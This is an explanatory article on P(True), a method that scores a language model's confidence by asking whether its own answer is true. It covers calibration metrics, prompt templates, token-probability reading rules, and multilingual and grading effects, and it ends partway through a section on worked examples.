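# P(True): asking a language model whether its own answer is true

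## What it means for confidence to track accuracy

P(True) is a confidence score for the answers of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a first prompt asks a model who the first president of the United States was, and the model answers "George Washington". A second prompt shows the model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.93, then P(True) for this answer is 0.93. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues named the method and gave it its usual form in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic.

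A confidence score is useful because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so the wording of an answer gives readers little indication of whether it is true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, argued that users would know how far to trust each statement if models also conveyed reliable confidence in it. Their argument covered the models of the day, which often stated falsehoods, and any model that makes claims with no known true answer, such as economic forecasts. Software can also use the score for selective answering, in which a system withholds answers whose confidence doesn't pass a threshold.

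Even recent models can state a confidence that doesn't match their accuracy when asked how sure they are. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro give a confidence between 0 and 100 after each answer. It gave exactly 100 for 68.4% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

### Tokens, probabilities and kinds of model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

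p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature. If two tokens have logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution and reduces that probability to 0.73, while a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution and increases it to 0.98. The ranking of the tokens stays the same.

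To write an answer, the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An answer produced this way is called a sample, and the same question can yield different samples. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the most probable token every time.

Sequence likelihood, the product of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, is a flawed measure of confidence because it measures how probable one particular wording was. A model may give nearly all its probability to answers that name Paris as the capital of France, but divide it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence, so that each wording has a modest likelihood. Lin and her co-authors made this objection in 2022, and it is one reason for asking a separate question whose answer is a single token.

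There is some reason to expect the probability of such a token to match how often it is correct. A base model is trained only to predict text, and it is penalised more the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes why this favours accurate probabilities. If a model regularly gave 70% to predictions that came true 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities slightly would reduce its loss, and long training should make such an easy correction. When the whole answer is a single token, as with True/False or a lettered choice, reliable token probabilities are also reliable measures of confidence in the answer.

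An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and hold conversations, so the argument about prediction loss no longer applies to it. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (August 2025) compared openly available models with and without this tuning on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and reported visible overconfidence after tuning, whichever instruction data the developers had used. Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with base models, so their results do not automatically carry over to the tuned models that most people now use.

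### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can track accuracy in two ways. Calibration means that the scores match how often the answers are correct, so about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Discrimination means that correct answers tend to get higher scores than incorrect ones, whatever the absolute values are. Scores can have either property without the other.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Five answers get a confidence of 0.9, and four of these are right. The other five get 0.5, and two are right.

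The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

In the example, the bin at 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.8 and the bin at 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.4. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.10.

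The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins. The four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the wrong one at 0.9 contributes 0.81, and the five answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.10, so the mean over ten answers is 0.21. Lower is better, and giving 0.5 to every answer always yields 0.25.

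AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Six correct answers and four incorrect ones make 24 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

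The table sets these results beside two other ways of scoring the same ten answers.

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five (four right), 0.5 for five (two right) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 for the six right answers, 0.01 for the four wrong ones | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

A constant score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten answers are right, but it can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also warns that, in practice, a method that always returns high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE when the model is nearly always right. The scores in the last row are badly calibrated, but a threshold between 0.01 and 0.02 would separate right answers from wrong ones without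 error.

Discrimination matters more for selective answering. With the original scores, a threshold of 0.8 keeps five answers and raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, whereas with the constant score, any threshold keeps either all the answers or none. Someone who reads one score for one answer needs calibration as well. Poor calibration is usually easier to fix, since anyone with enough marked answers can rescale the scores to match the observed frequencies. Rescaling does not change the order of the answers, so it cannot improve a poor AUROC.

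ECE also depends on how predictions are binned, which matters when comparing papers. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. Many later papers, including *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), divide the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width. When most scores lie close together, many equal-width bins are nearly empty, and a handful of answers determines the accuracy of each. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal counts for this reason.

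The choice of bins can change the ECE considerably. For one set of MMLU answers and stated confidences from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Dai and Wang computed an ECE of 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with equal-count bins. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 0.115 and 0.078. The models kept repeating a few round numbers, which makes the bin boundaries unusually important. When the same models used a scale from 0 to 20, the two methods differed by less than 0.01. If one paper reports an ECE of 0.05 and another reports 0.08, the difference may therefore be due only to the binning. Brier scores and AUROC avoid this problem, although both still depend on which questions the researchers chose.

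### Two precursors

Before P(True) was named, researchers tried other ways of connecting a model's confidence to its correctness. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) put trivia questions to BlenderBot, a conversational model from Facebook, and had people mark each reply for correctness and for how certain its wording sounded. BlenderBot got only 4.8% of the questions right but answered 29% of them in a confident tone. About 14% of those confident answers were correct.

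As a remedy, the researchers trained a small network, the calibrator, on 50,000 questions to predict from BlenderBot's internal states whether a reply was correct. A retrained version of the chatbot then rephrased each reply with more or less certainty, depending on the prediction. The share of confident replies that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, largely because the chatbot sounded confident less often. Out of 3,793 test replies, the number with a confident tone fell from 1,062 to 72, so the number that were both confident and correct fell from about 145 to 28.

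The calibrator's ECE was 0.018 with twenty equal-width bins, but so few answers were correct that a fixed score of 0.048 would have done about as well on that measure. The rise in accuracy among the confident replies is better evidence that the calibrator could tell right answers from wrong ones. Mielke and colleagues also found that a calibrator could predict correctness almost as reliably from the question alone, so it had partly learned which kinds of question the chatbot tended to get wrong.

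Lin, Hilton and Evans tested a signal much closer to P(True). After GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, had answered an arithmetic question, they added a "True/false" field and read the log-probability of the token "True", which they called the indirect logit. Unlike P(True) in its usual form, this signal required further training, on about 10,000 of GPT-3's own answers to addition and subtraction problems, each labelled as correct or incorrect. They then tested the signal on other kinds of arithmetic and compared it with sequence likelihood, with a confidence that GPT-3 had been trained to write out, and with a constant probability for every answer.

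On multiplication and division, the True/False signal had a Brier score of 0.117, better than the constant's 0.153, but sequence likelihood reached 0.104 without training. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below a given number, the signal scored 0.337, barely better than the constant's 0.341 and much worse than the 0.220 for written confidence. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks, but it answered 65% of these new questions correctly, and the signal stayed far too low. Lin and colleagues suspected that the model had overfitted to the training tasks. Their experiment showed that the probability of "True" could carry information about correctness outside the training set, but it gave little reason to prefer that probability to the alternatives.

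### From lettered choices to True or False

Kadavath and colleagues cite both papers as close to their own. They asked what a base model could do with a suitable prompt and no extra training, and they began with answers that people had written. Their models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The tests included multiple-choice tasks from BIG Bench (a large collaborative collection), MMLU, LogiQA's logic puzzles, QuALITY's reading questions, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions.

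Each prompt labeled the answer options with letters, and the researchers read the probability the model gave to each letter. In this format the largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, which was hard for them, and on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt contained five solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks the researchers saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so a model could do badly at a task and still be well calibrated on it.

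Labeling the answer options with letters contributed a good deal to the good calibration. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format, which requires a model to write out the chosen answer in full. With letters, each option is a single token, so probability is no longer split between paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

With a lettered list, however, the probabilities of the options add up to about 1 whether or not the list contains a correct answer, so a model can do well just by comparing the options. Kadavath and colleagues wanted to know whether it could judge each option independently. They replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which becomes the right choice when the deleted option was the correct one. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and calibration for that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter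 model chose it too rarely, and neither five nor twenty solved examples fixed this. The replacement makes some questions ambiguous, but the researchers judged it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU.

Later work has found the same weakness in much larger models. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions where "none of the above" could sensibly replace an option, and let them reason in writing before choosing. The paper reports that accuracy dropped by 30–50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. Large models also did worse, with DeepSeek-V3 falling from 90.8% to 65.7%. When the phrase replaced a wrong option, scores stayed in line with the ordinary test.

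Part of the trouble may be that models are biased against choosing "none of the above". Tam and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions with this option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was the right answer, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. The training evidently made the model more likely to choose the option, and it is hard to tell how much better the model became at rejecting bad answers.

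By October 2026, results were more uneven. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three models that select from a supplied list, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists with every correct choice removed. When the remaining choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models picked "none of the above" 93–100% of the time. When the wrong choices were plausible, they picked it 79–88% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 7–37% of the time on a set of European human rights cases. Results on the same lists without a "none of the above" option bear directly on the worry from 2022, because the models still gave their selections a mean confidence of 0.74 to 0.87 on the legal cases and on a tool-selection set, even though every choice was wrong.

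In 2022 the researchers avoided the difficulty by no longer asking the model to compare options. They showed it a question with one proposed answer and asked whether that answer was true or false. The model can then give a low probability of "True" to every candidate on a list, including when none is correct. The question also works without a list, as is normal when a model writes its own answer, and the reply is still a single token. However, nothing forces the judgements to be consistent with each other, so a model could give a probability of 0.8 to each of three incompatible answers.

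For the first test, Kadavath and colleagues used each multiple-choice question twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong option picked at random. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on the BIG Bench questions, and results on MMLU were similar. The model was overconfident near the extremes. Answers with a P(True) close to 1 were right less often than the score implied, and those with a P(True) close to 0 were right more often.

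Half of the proposed answers in this test were correct by design, so a model that gave 0.5 every time would have had perfect calibration too. The largest model did not do this, since its scores spread out toward both ends of the scale. But the wrong answers were random picks from options that people had written, and many were probably easy to reject. A model's own mistakes are harder for it to catch, because it had already given a fair amount of probability to the wrong answer it produced.

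## How the question is asked and the probability of True is read

Kadavath and colleagues drew the answer to be judged at random, at a temperature of 1. Many later experiments pick the most probable token at every step instead, so that each question has one fixed answer. The second prompt then puts the question and the answer into a template:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
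Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The template ends just before the verdict, and the experimenter reads the probabilities the model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the continuation. The model doesn't have to write anything. The probability of "(A)" is P(True) for the answer "Sydney".

This template does not identify the proposed answer as the model's own. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish their own samples from text that someone else supplied. The template therefore also works for answers from a person or another model.

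Some later prompts tell the model that the answer is its own. In *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) tested models that take both images and text. They put the True/False question straight after the model's reply in the same conversation and asked whether "your immediately previous answer" was correct. They also told the model to be critical because the answer might be wrong, which could by itself lower the scores.

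In the 2022 template, the experimenter reads the probability of the letter that stands for "True". Many later versions drop the lettered options, ask for a one-word reply and read the probability of "True" or "Yes". The prompt in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), for example, ends with an instruction to answer only "True" or "False". A word's probability is harder to read than a letter's, because a vocabulary often has separate tokens for "True", "true" and " True" with a leading space. But a letter's probability includes any general bias the model has toward that letter.

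LM-Polygraph, an open-source library for measuring uncertainty, mixes the two formats. In its *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.prompt*, the prompt lists "(A) True" and "(B) False", but the program looks up the probability of the single token "True". A model that follows the format will put most of its probability on "(A)", or on the opening bracket if its vocabulary splits "(A)" into separate tokens, so "True" gets only some of what is left. The resulting score might still rank answers usefully, but its absolute value is a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right.

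### Turning token probabilities into a score

The simplest rule takes the probability of "True" as it stands. Other tokens always get some probability too, so "True" and "False" together add up to less than 1. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use a normalised version that leaves the other tokens out:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

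Both probabilities are exponentials of logits divided by the same sum, which cancels. At a temperature of 1 the formula becomes

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z("True") − z("False"))))

The probability of "True", normalized over "True" and "False", is the logistic function of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit. Equal logits give 0.5, and each additional unit of difference multiplies the odds of "True" by about 2.7. Other tokens' logits have no effect.

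The formula doesn't specify how to handle several spellings of one word. Suppose the next token is "True" with probability 0.30, " True" (with a leading space) with probability 0.18, and "False" with probability 0.12, while other tokens share the remaining 0.40. There are at least five possible rules for computing P(True) from these probabilities.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "True" without a space only | 0.30 | 0.30 |
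| All spellings of "True" | 0.30 + 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Most probable spelling of each word, normalised | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.12) | 0.71 |
| All spellings of each word, normalised | 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) | 0.80 |
| One minus the probability of "False" | 1 − 0.12 | 0.88 |

Papers that use different rules therefore report different quantities under the same name. Yeom and colleagues use the rule that gives 0.71. They take the largest logit among "True" and "true", each with and without a leading space, do the same for "False", and apply the logistic function to the difference. LM-Polygraph uses the first rule and reports the negative logarithm of the probability as an uncertainty, so higher values mean less confidence. A probability of 0.30 gives an uncertainty of 1.20.

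The rules nearly agree when one spelling of each word takes almost all the probability. When much of the probability goes elsewhere, they diverge and can rank answers differently. Suppose a second answer has a total of 0.55 for "True" and 0.40 for "False". It ranks above the answer in the table by raw total (0.55 against 0.48) but below it by normalised score (0.58 against 0.80). The choice of rule can therefore change the AUROC.

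*P(True)*, a documentation page for a software library from the American healthcare company CVS Health, gives another rule. If the model replies "True", the score is the probability of that token. If it replies "False", the score is 1 minus the probability of "False". This works well when the two words share nearly all the probability, but otherwise the score can jump in the wrong direction. For example, if "True" has a probability of 0.40 and "False" 0.39, the most probable reply is "True" and the score is 0.40. If the two probabilities are swapped, the most probable reply is "False" and the score rises to 0.60.

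### When the next token is neither word

The base models of 2022 continued the text they were given, and the natural continuation of "The proposed answer is:" was one of the two options. An instruction-tuned model instead starts a new reply, which may open with asterisks for bold type, with "The", or with a marker that begins written reasoning. The probabilities of "True" and "False" at that position can then be tiny, and normalising them hides this, because probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001 give the same score of 0.80 as probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20.

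Yeom and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B how much damage this can do. Qwen3-8B is an open model from Alibaba that can answer with or without written reasoning, depending on a setting in its chat template. They switched reasoning off for their main results. In a separate run, they judged the same 34,560 answers with reasoning switched on, but still read the next token, before the model had done any reasoning.

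| Qwen3-8B, same answers | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, next token read |
|---|---|---|
| Median P(True) | 1.000 | 0.516 |
| AUROC | 0.862 | 0.572 |
| ECE | 0.236 | 0.143 |
| Brier score | 0.238 | 0.270 |

With the setting on, the score barely separated right answers from wrong ones, yet the ECE improved. This is probably because the model got 50.2% of the questions right, so scores that cluster around 0.5 have a low calibration error even if they carry almost no information. Someone who checked only the ECE would have chosen the broken way of reading the probability. The experiment doesn't show whether reasoning helps a model judge its answers, because the model had no chance to reason.

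One remedy is to let the model write its verdict and then find where "True" or "False" occurs in it. Smith and Ferrie compared this with other ways of reading the verdict. Several models answered the same question about an image, or one model answered it three times. Each model then judged its own answer, and the answer with the highest confidence became the final one. They tested 34 confidence scores, seven of them versions of P(True), on 20 datasets with 24 combinations of models.

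| Version | What it reads |
|---|---|
| P(True) | The written verdict: 1 if it contains a word such as "true" or "correct", 0 if it contains one such as "false" or "unsure" |
| Confidence | The probability of "True" at the first position of the verdict |
| Confidence, normalised | The same, divided by the total for "True" and "False" |
| Search | The probability of "True" at the last position where the model wrote either word |
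| Search, normalised | At that position, all tokens containing "true", divided by all tokens containing "true" or "false" |
| All Tokens | The normalised score, averaged over every position where either word is among the likely tokens |
| Entropy | The log-odds of the normalised Search score, multiplied by how uncertain the model was, on average, about the tokens of its original answer |

The plain version in the first row uses no probabilities from the verdict, and Smith and Ferrie report that it did not perform very well. Versions that used the probability of "True" were among the best of the 34 scores, but even the best scores came first, or within 0.5% of first, in only about 30% of the experiments.

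The Confidence version had the highest share of wins, but Smith and Ferrie call its lead spurious. They traced it to GLM-4.6V, an open vision-language model that almost always opens its verdict with a formatting token. On one question that GLM had answered correctly, "True" had a probability of 0.4% at the first position and 94.6% at the position where GLM wrote it. On another that it had answered incorrectly, the figures were 2.6% and 98.9%. Because the first-position score was close to zero whether GLM was right or wrong, the method almost never selected GLM. GLM was often the weaker model, so rarely selecting it raised overall accuracy.

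Two pairs of models show how much this result depended on luck. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, GLM alone scored 62.5%.

| GLM-4.6V paired with | Partner alone | Pair, Confidence version | Pair, Search version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning | 72.3% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning | 67.7% | 62.4% | 70.7% |

In the first pair, the Confidence version was about as accurate as Qwen alone. In the second pair, Qwen's verdict also did not begin with "True" or "False", but with its reasoning. The pair's accuracy fell to GLM's level, which suggests that the first-position scores now favoured GLM. The Search version beat both models on the second pair. It did badly on the first because it correctly retrieved GLM's verdicts, which were overconfident. Finding the right token fixes only the reading error, and the model's judgement may still be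 poor.

Smith and Ferrie consider Search the best version overall. They also found that normalising made results worse across their many datasets and models, contrary to an earlier paper. At the first position, GLM may again be part of the explanation. If "True" and "False" are both improbable there but "True" is the likelier of the two, dividing by their small total restores a high score, and GLM would no longer be accidentally excluded. The study measured how well each version picked among competing answers, not calibration, so it doesn't show that normalised scores match accuracy less well. Its result is still a reason to test normalisation before adopting it.

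### When the list of probabilities is cut short

Software often returns only the most probable tokens at each position. Smith and Ferrie kept the top 20 to save computation, and "True" or "False" can be missing from such a list. If only "True" is listed, they use its probability, and if only "False" is listed, they use 1 minus the probability of "False". In the second case, this estimate can be far too high. If "False" has a probability of 0.60, the estimate for "True" is 0.40, even though unrelated tokens may account for nearly all of that 0.40.

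The effect of the cut-off depends on the probability of the word that is listed. A token outside the top 20 is at most as probable as each of the 20 tokens above it, so its probability can't exceed 1/21, or about 0.048. If "True" has 0.90, a missing "False" can have at most 0.005, because the other 19 listed tokens are each at least as probable and must share the remaining 0.10 with it. The normalised score then lies between 0.994 and 1. If "True" has only 0.03, a missing "False" could have anywhere from zero to almost 0.03, so the normalised score could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1. If both words are missing, the score can't be computed.

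A simple safeguard is to record the combined probability of "True" and "False" along with the score. The reading rule hardly matters when this sum is close to 1, and the cut-off does no harm. If the sum is small, most of the probability is on other words, and the score is unreliable under every rule.

### Counting verdicts without token probabilities

A rule that uses token probabilities works only if the person applying it can see them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can see the probability of every possible next token. According to LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.p_true*, the library's version of P(True) works only with models whose internals are accessible in this way. When a company offers a model only over the internet, the company decides whether to return token probabilities and for how many tokens.

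If users can't see the model's probabilities, they can ask the True/False question many times and count the verdicts. Each verdict is a random draw from those probabilities, so the share of "True" approaches P(True) as the number of draws grows. In the example from the first table, 100 replies would contain about 48 with "True", 12 with "False" and 40 with something else. Counting all replies gives 0.48, and leaving out the 40 unusable ones gives 0.80. The spelling of the words and any formatting at the start of the reply no longer matter, as long as the verdict appears somewhere.

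The count is imprecise unless there are many draws. Its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true probability and n is the number of draws. For a probability of 0.80, the standard error is 0.09 with 20 draws and 0.04 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and each draw costs another request.

The lack of precision is a particular problem near 1, because models often give most of their answers very high scores. If the model's probability of "True" is 0.99, all 20 verdicts will be "True" 82% of the time, and if it is 0.95, 36% of the time. Many answers then get a score of exactly 1 and can't be ranked against each other. Token probabilities would separate 0.95 from 0.99, and even 0.99 from 0.999.

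At a temperature of 1, the share of sampled answers that are True estimates the model's own probability. At a temperature near zero, the model gives the same verdict every time, so the score is always 0 or 1. Other temperatures also distort the estimate. If the normalised score is 0.80 at a temperature of 1, the share will approach 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.67 at 2.

Counting verdicts on one answer differs from asking the original question repeatedly and counting how many answers agree, because the second method never asks the model to judge an answer. If the model reasons in writing before each verdict, the share of "True" verdicts then reflects how that reasoning varies from one attempt to the next.

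### The order and wording of the options

The wording of the prompt can also change the score, even when the answer stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues write that the fixed prompt they used for self-evaluation was "simply the first prompt we tried". In all the examples they print, "True" is option (A) and "False" is option (B), so a general preference for the letter A, or for whichever option comes first, would raise every score.

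Yeom and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which the order and labels of the options changed models' results on ordinary multiple-choice questions. These studies give reason to suspect the same effect in a question with two options, but they don't establish its size for P(True).

Suppose the content of an answer gives "True" a lead of 1 logit over "False", and the model also adds 1 logit to whichever option is at (A). With "True" at (A), the logit difference is 2 and the score is 0.88. With the options reversed, the difference is 0 and the score is 0.50. Averaging the two differences removes the effect of position, leaving a difference of 1 and a score of 0.73.

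A constant preference for one option letter shifts all the normalised scores in the same direction without changing their order, so it harms calibration but not AUROC. If the preference varies between questions, for instance because the model chooses A only when it has no idea, it also harms the ranking. Asking with the options in both orders shows whether the preference is constant and takes one more prompt per answer.

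Replacing the letters with the words "True" and "False" removes any bias toward a letter. The model may still be biased toward one of the words, and swapping the order of the options doesn't cancel that bias. To cancel it, the experimenter would also have to ask the reverse question, such as whether the answer is false.

The wording of the proposed answer also affects its P(True) score. Matta and colleagues tested this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered each question 16 times. The same model then grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers compared the P(True) scores within each group. Different wordings of the same answer could get very different scores, even though they were all true or all false.

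Normalising by the total for "True" and "False" makes the probabilities of the two verdicts on one answer add up to 1, but it doesn't constrain the scores of different answers to the same question. In the same experiment, Matta and colleagues averaged the scores within each group and added up the averages. At most one group can be right, so the total should have been close to 1, but on average it was off by 4.1. The total can't be negative, so it can't fall short of 1 by more than 1. The totals must therefore often have been far too high, with the model giving several incompatible answers a high probability of being true.

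### The language of the question

Yeom and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of how the True/False question affects the score. They separately varied three languages that earlier studies had usually changed together: the language of the original question, the language requested for the answer, and the language of the True/False question. Each could be English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Hindi.

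Ten instruction-tuned, open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered 960 questions from each of three benchmarks. LSQA has questions on history, geography, society and celebrities connected with each of the six languages tested. MMMLU is a professional translation of the MMLU exam questions, and TriviaQA has trivia questions. Each model answered every question 36 times, once for each combination of question language and requested answer language. It then judged each answer six times, once with the True/False prompt in each language. This produced about 1.04 million answers and 6.2 million judgements. The answer stayed the same across the six judgements, so any difference between them came from the prompt.

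Only the instructions were translated, not the original question or the answer. The probability was still read from the English words "True" and "False" because each is a single token in all ten models' vocabularies. In French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least one of the translated words splits into several tokens in most of the vocabularies, so the next token's probability would cover only a fragment of the word. For French, that fragment is a single letter in nine of the ten vocabularies.

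Averaged over all the language combinations, the scores were badly calibrated on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSQA | 51.1% | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| MMMLU | 52.3% | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| TriviaQA | 31.6% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

All three Brier scores are worse than 0.25, the score from assigning every answer a probability of 0.5. The raw P(True) values were therefore worse than uninformative as probabilities, but they were still useful for ranking answers, especially on LSQA and TriviaQA.

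Changing only the language of the True/False prompt moved the average ECE by up to 0.04 and the average AUROC by at most 0.02. French prompts gave the lowest ECE on all three benchmarks, and Korean or Chinese prompts gave the highest. A shift of 0.04 is modest next to an ECE of 0.27 to 0.37, but switching only this prompt from English to another language reversed the ECE order of six out of 45 pairs of models. Llama-3.2-3B dropped from second place to ninth.

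The averages also hide large changes for single answers. One model, asked in English when the Great Fire of London occurred, correctly replied in French that it lasted from 2 to 6 September 1666. The answer's P(True) was 1.00 when the prompt was in English or French, 0.18 in Korean, 0.03 in Japanese, 0.0001 in Chinese and 0.00000003 in Hindi. This is an extreme case, which the researchers picked because it had the widest range among 109 comparable answers that people had checked. Another answer, which named *A Midsummer Night's Dream* as the play with a fairy called Cobweb, scored at least 0.999 in all six languages.

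On LSQA and TriviaQA, asking for the answer in the same language as the original question or the True/False prompt improved discrimination slightly, raising the AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03, but did not improve calibration. The English labels may explain part of the effect of the prompt's language, since a Hindi instruction to reply with an English word is unusual. The results also come from a single wording per language and from fairly small models, and larger models may be less sensitive.

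### Who decides whether an answer is right

Calibration and discrimination both compare the score with a judgment of whether the answer is correct, and in large experiments another program usually makes that judgment. Yeom and colleagues used M-Prometheus-14B, a language model trained to grade answers in many languages, and then had people check a sample of 1,080 answers. On the MMMLU answers in the sample, the grader marked 66.0% as correct, while the human reviewers accepted only 37.9%. In 55 cases, the grader accepted an answer even though the reviewer had marked the chosen option as wrong.

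For MMMLU the researchers therefore replaced the grader with a program that compares the chosen letter with the correct one. By this measure, the models were 19.8 percentage points more accurate on English questions than on Hindi ones. With the grader's marks, the gap would have been 3.8 points. The larger gap probably overstates the difference in language ability, because the translated questions contained errors. Reviewers found major defects in 38 of the 144 MMMLU items they examined, mostly mistranslated or corrupted options.

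A lenient grader can also make overconfident P(True) scores look better than they are. If a model gives its answers an average score of 0.90 and only 52% are right, it is overconfident by 0.38. If the grader marks 66% as right, the apparent gap shrinks to 0.24. The researchers continued to use M-Prometheus to grade the free-text answers of LSQA and TriviaQA, where it was stricter than the reviewers. It accepted 5.7 percentage points fewer answers than they did on LSQA and 7.7 fewer on TriviaQA, which would make overconfident scores look somewhat worse than they were.

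## Adding worked examples and brainstormed alternatives to the prompt

The plain True/False question gives a model one answer and nothing to compare it with. Kadavath and colleagues tried adding two things to the prompt: other answers the model had given to the same question, and worked examples before the new case.

The four base models were tested on TriviaQA and four other tasks. In Lambada, the models supply the missing last word of a story passage. The arithmetic problems ranged from 4 plus 9 to 622 × 363 − 596. GSM8K consists of school math word problems, for which the models judged whole written solutions. In HumanEval, the models write short Python functions that must pass a set of tests.

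### The prompt from 2022

For each question, the model first produces five samples at a temperature of 1. A second prompt repeats the question, lists the samples as "brainstormed ideas" and presents one of them for the model to judge. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. The prompt gives James Monroe as the possible answer, and the model judges it in the usual lettered format. The correct choice is False, because Jefferson was the third president.

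The worked examples came in two versions. One was a fixed prompt with six examples that resembled trivia, arithmetic and fill-in-the-blank questions, two of each. Each example included five brainstormed ideas, a proposed answer and the correct verdict, which was True for three of the six. The researchers used this prompt for every task, including programming. The other version was a 20-shot prompt, with labelled examples picked at random from the same test as the question being evaluated, so a trivia question came after 20 other trivia questions.

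The study compared three combinations:

| Solved cases | Alternatives in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompt with six cases | None |
| Fixed prompt with six cases | Five samples |
| 20 cases from the same test | Five samples |

### What each addition did

The fixed prompt contains six solved cases, but the paper calls runs with it "zero-shot" because none of the cases comes from the test. With this prompt and the brainstormed alternatives, the 52-billion-parameter model clearly gave correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones. But the scores were poor estimates of the probability that an answer was correct. They were typically close to 0.5, and on arithmetic almost all of them were above 0.5, whether the answer was right or wrong.

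Showing the model brainstormed alternatives improved self-evaluation significantly on TriviaQA, Lambada and arithmetic, and less on the long answers of GSM8K and HumanEval. Adding more worked examples from the same test mainly improved calibration and had little effect on AUROC. Combining 20 worked examples with five sampled answers gave the best Brier score on every task. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general.

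None of the three combinations includes 20 worked examples from the test but leaves out the alternatives. The study therefore measured the benefit of alternatives only with the fixed prompt, where calibration was poor. Alternatives might help less once a model has seen 20 relevant examples.

The template in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.p_true_sampling* includes brainstormed alternatives but no worked examples. Anyone who uses this ready-made software as documented therefore omits the examples, which Kadavath and colleagues found important for calibration.

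### Why solved cases would improve calibration more than ranking

Labelled examples from the same test indicate how often the model is right on this kind of question. In Bayesian terms, the odds that an answer is true are the product of two numbers:

odds(True) = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

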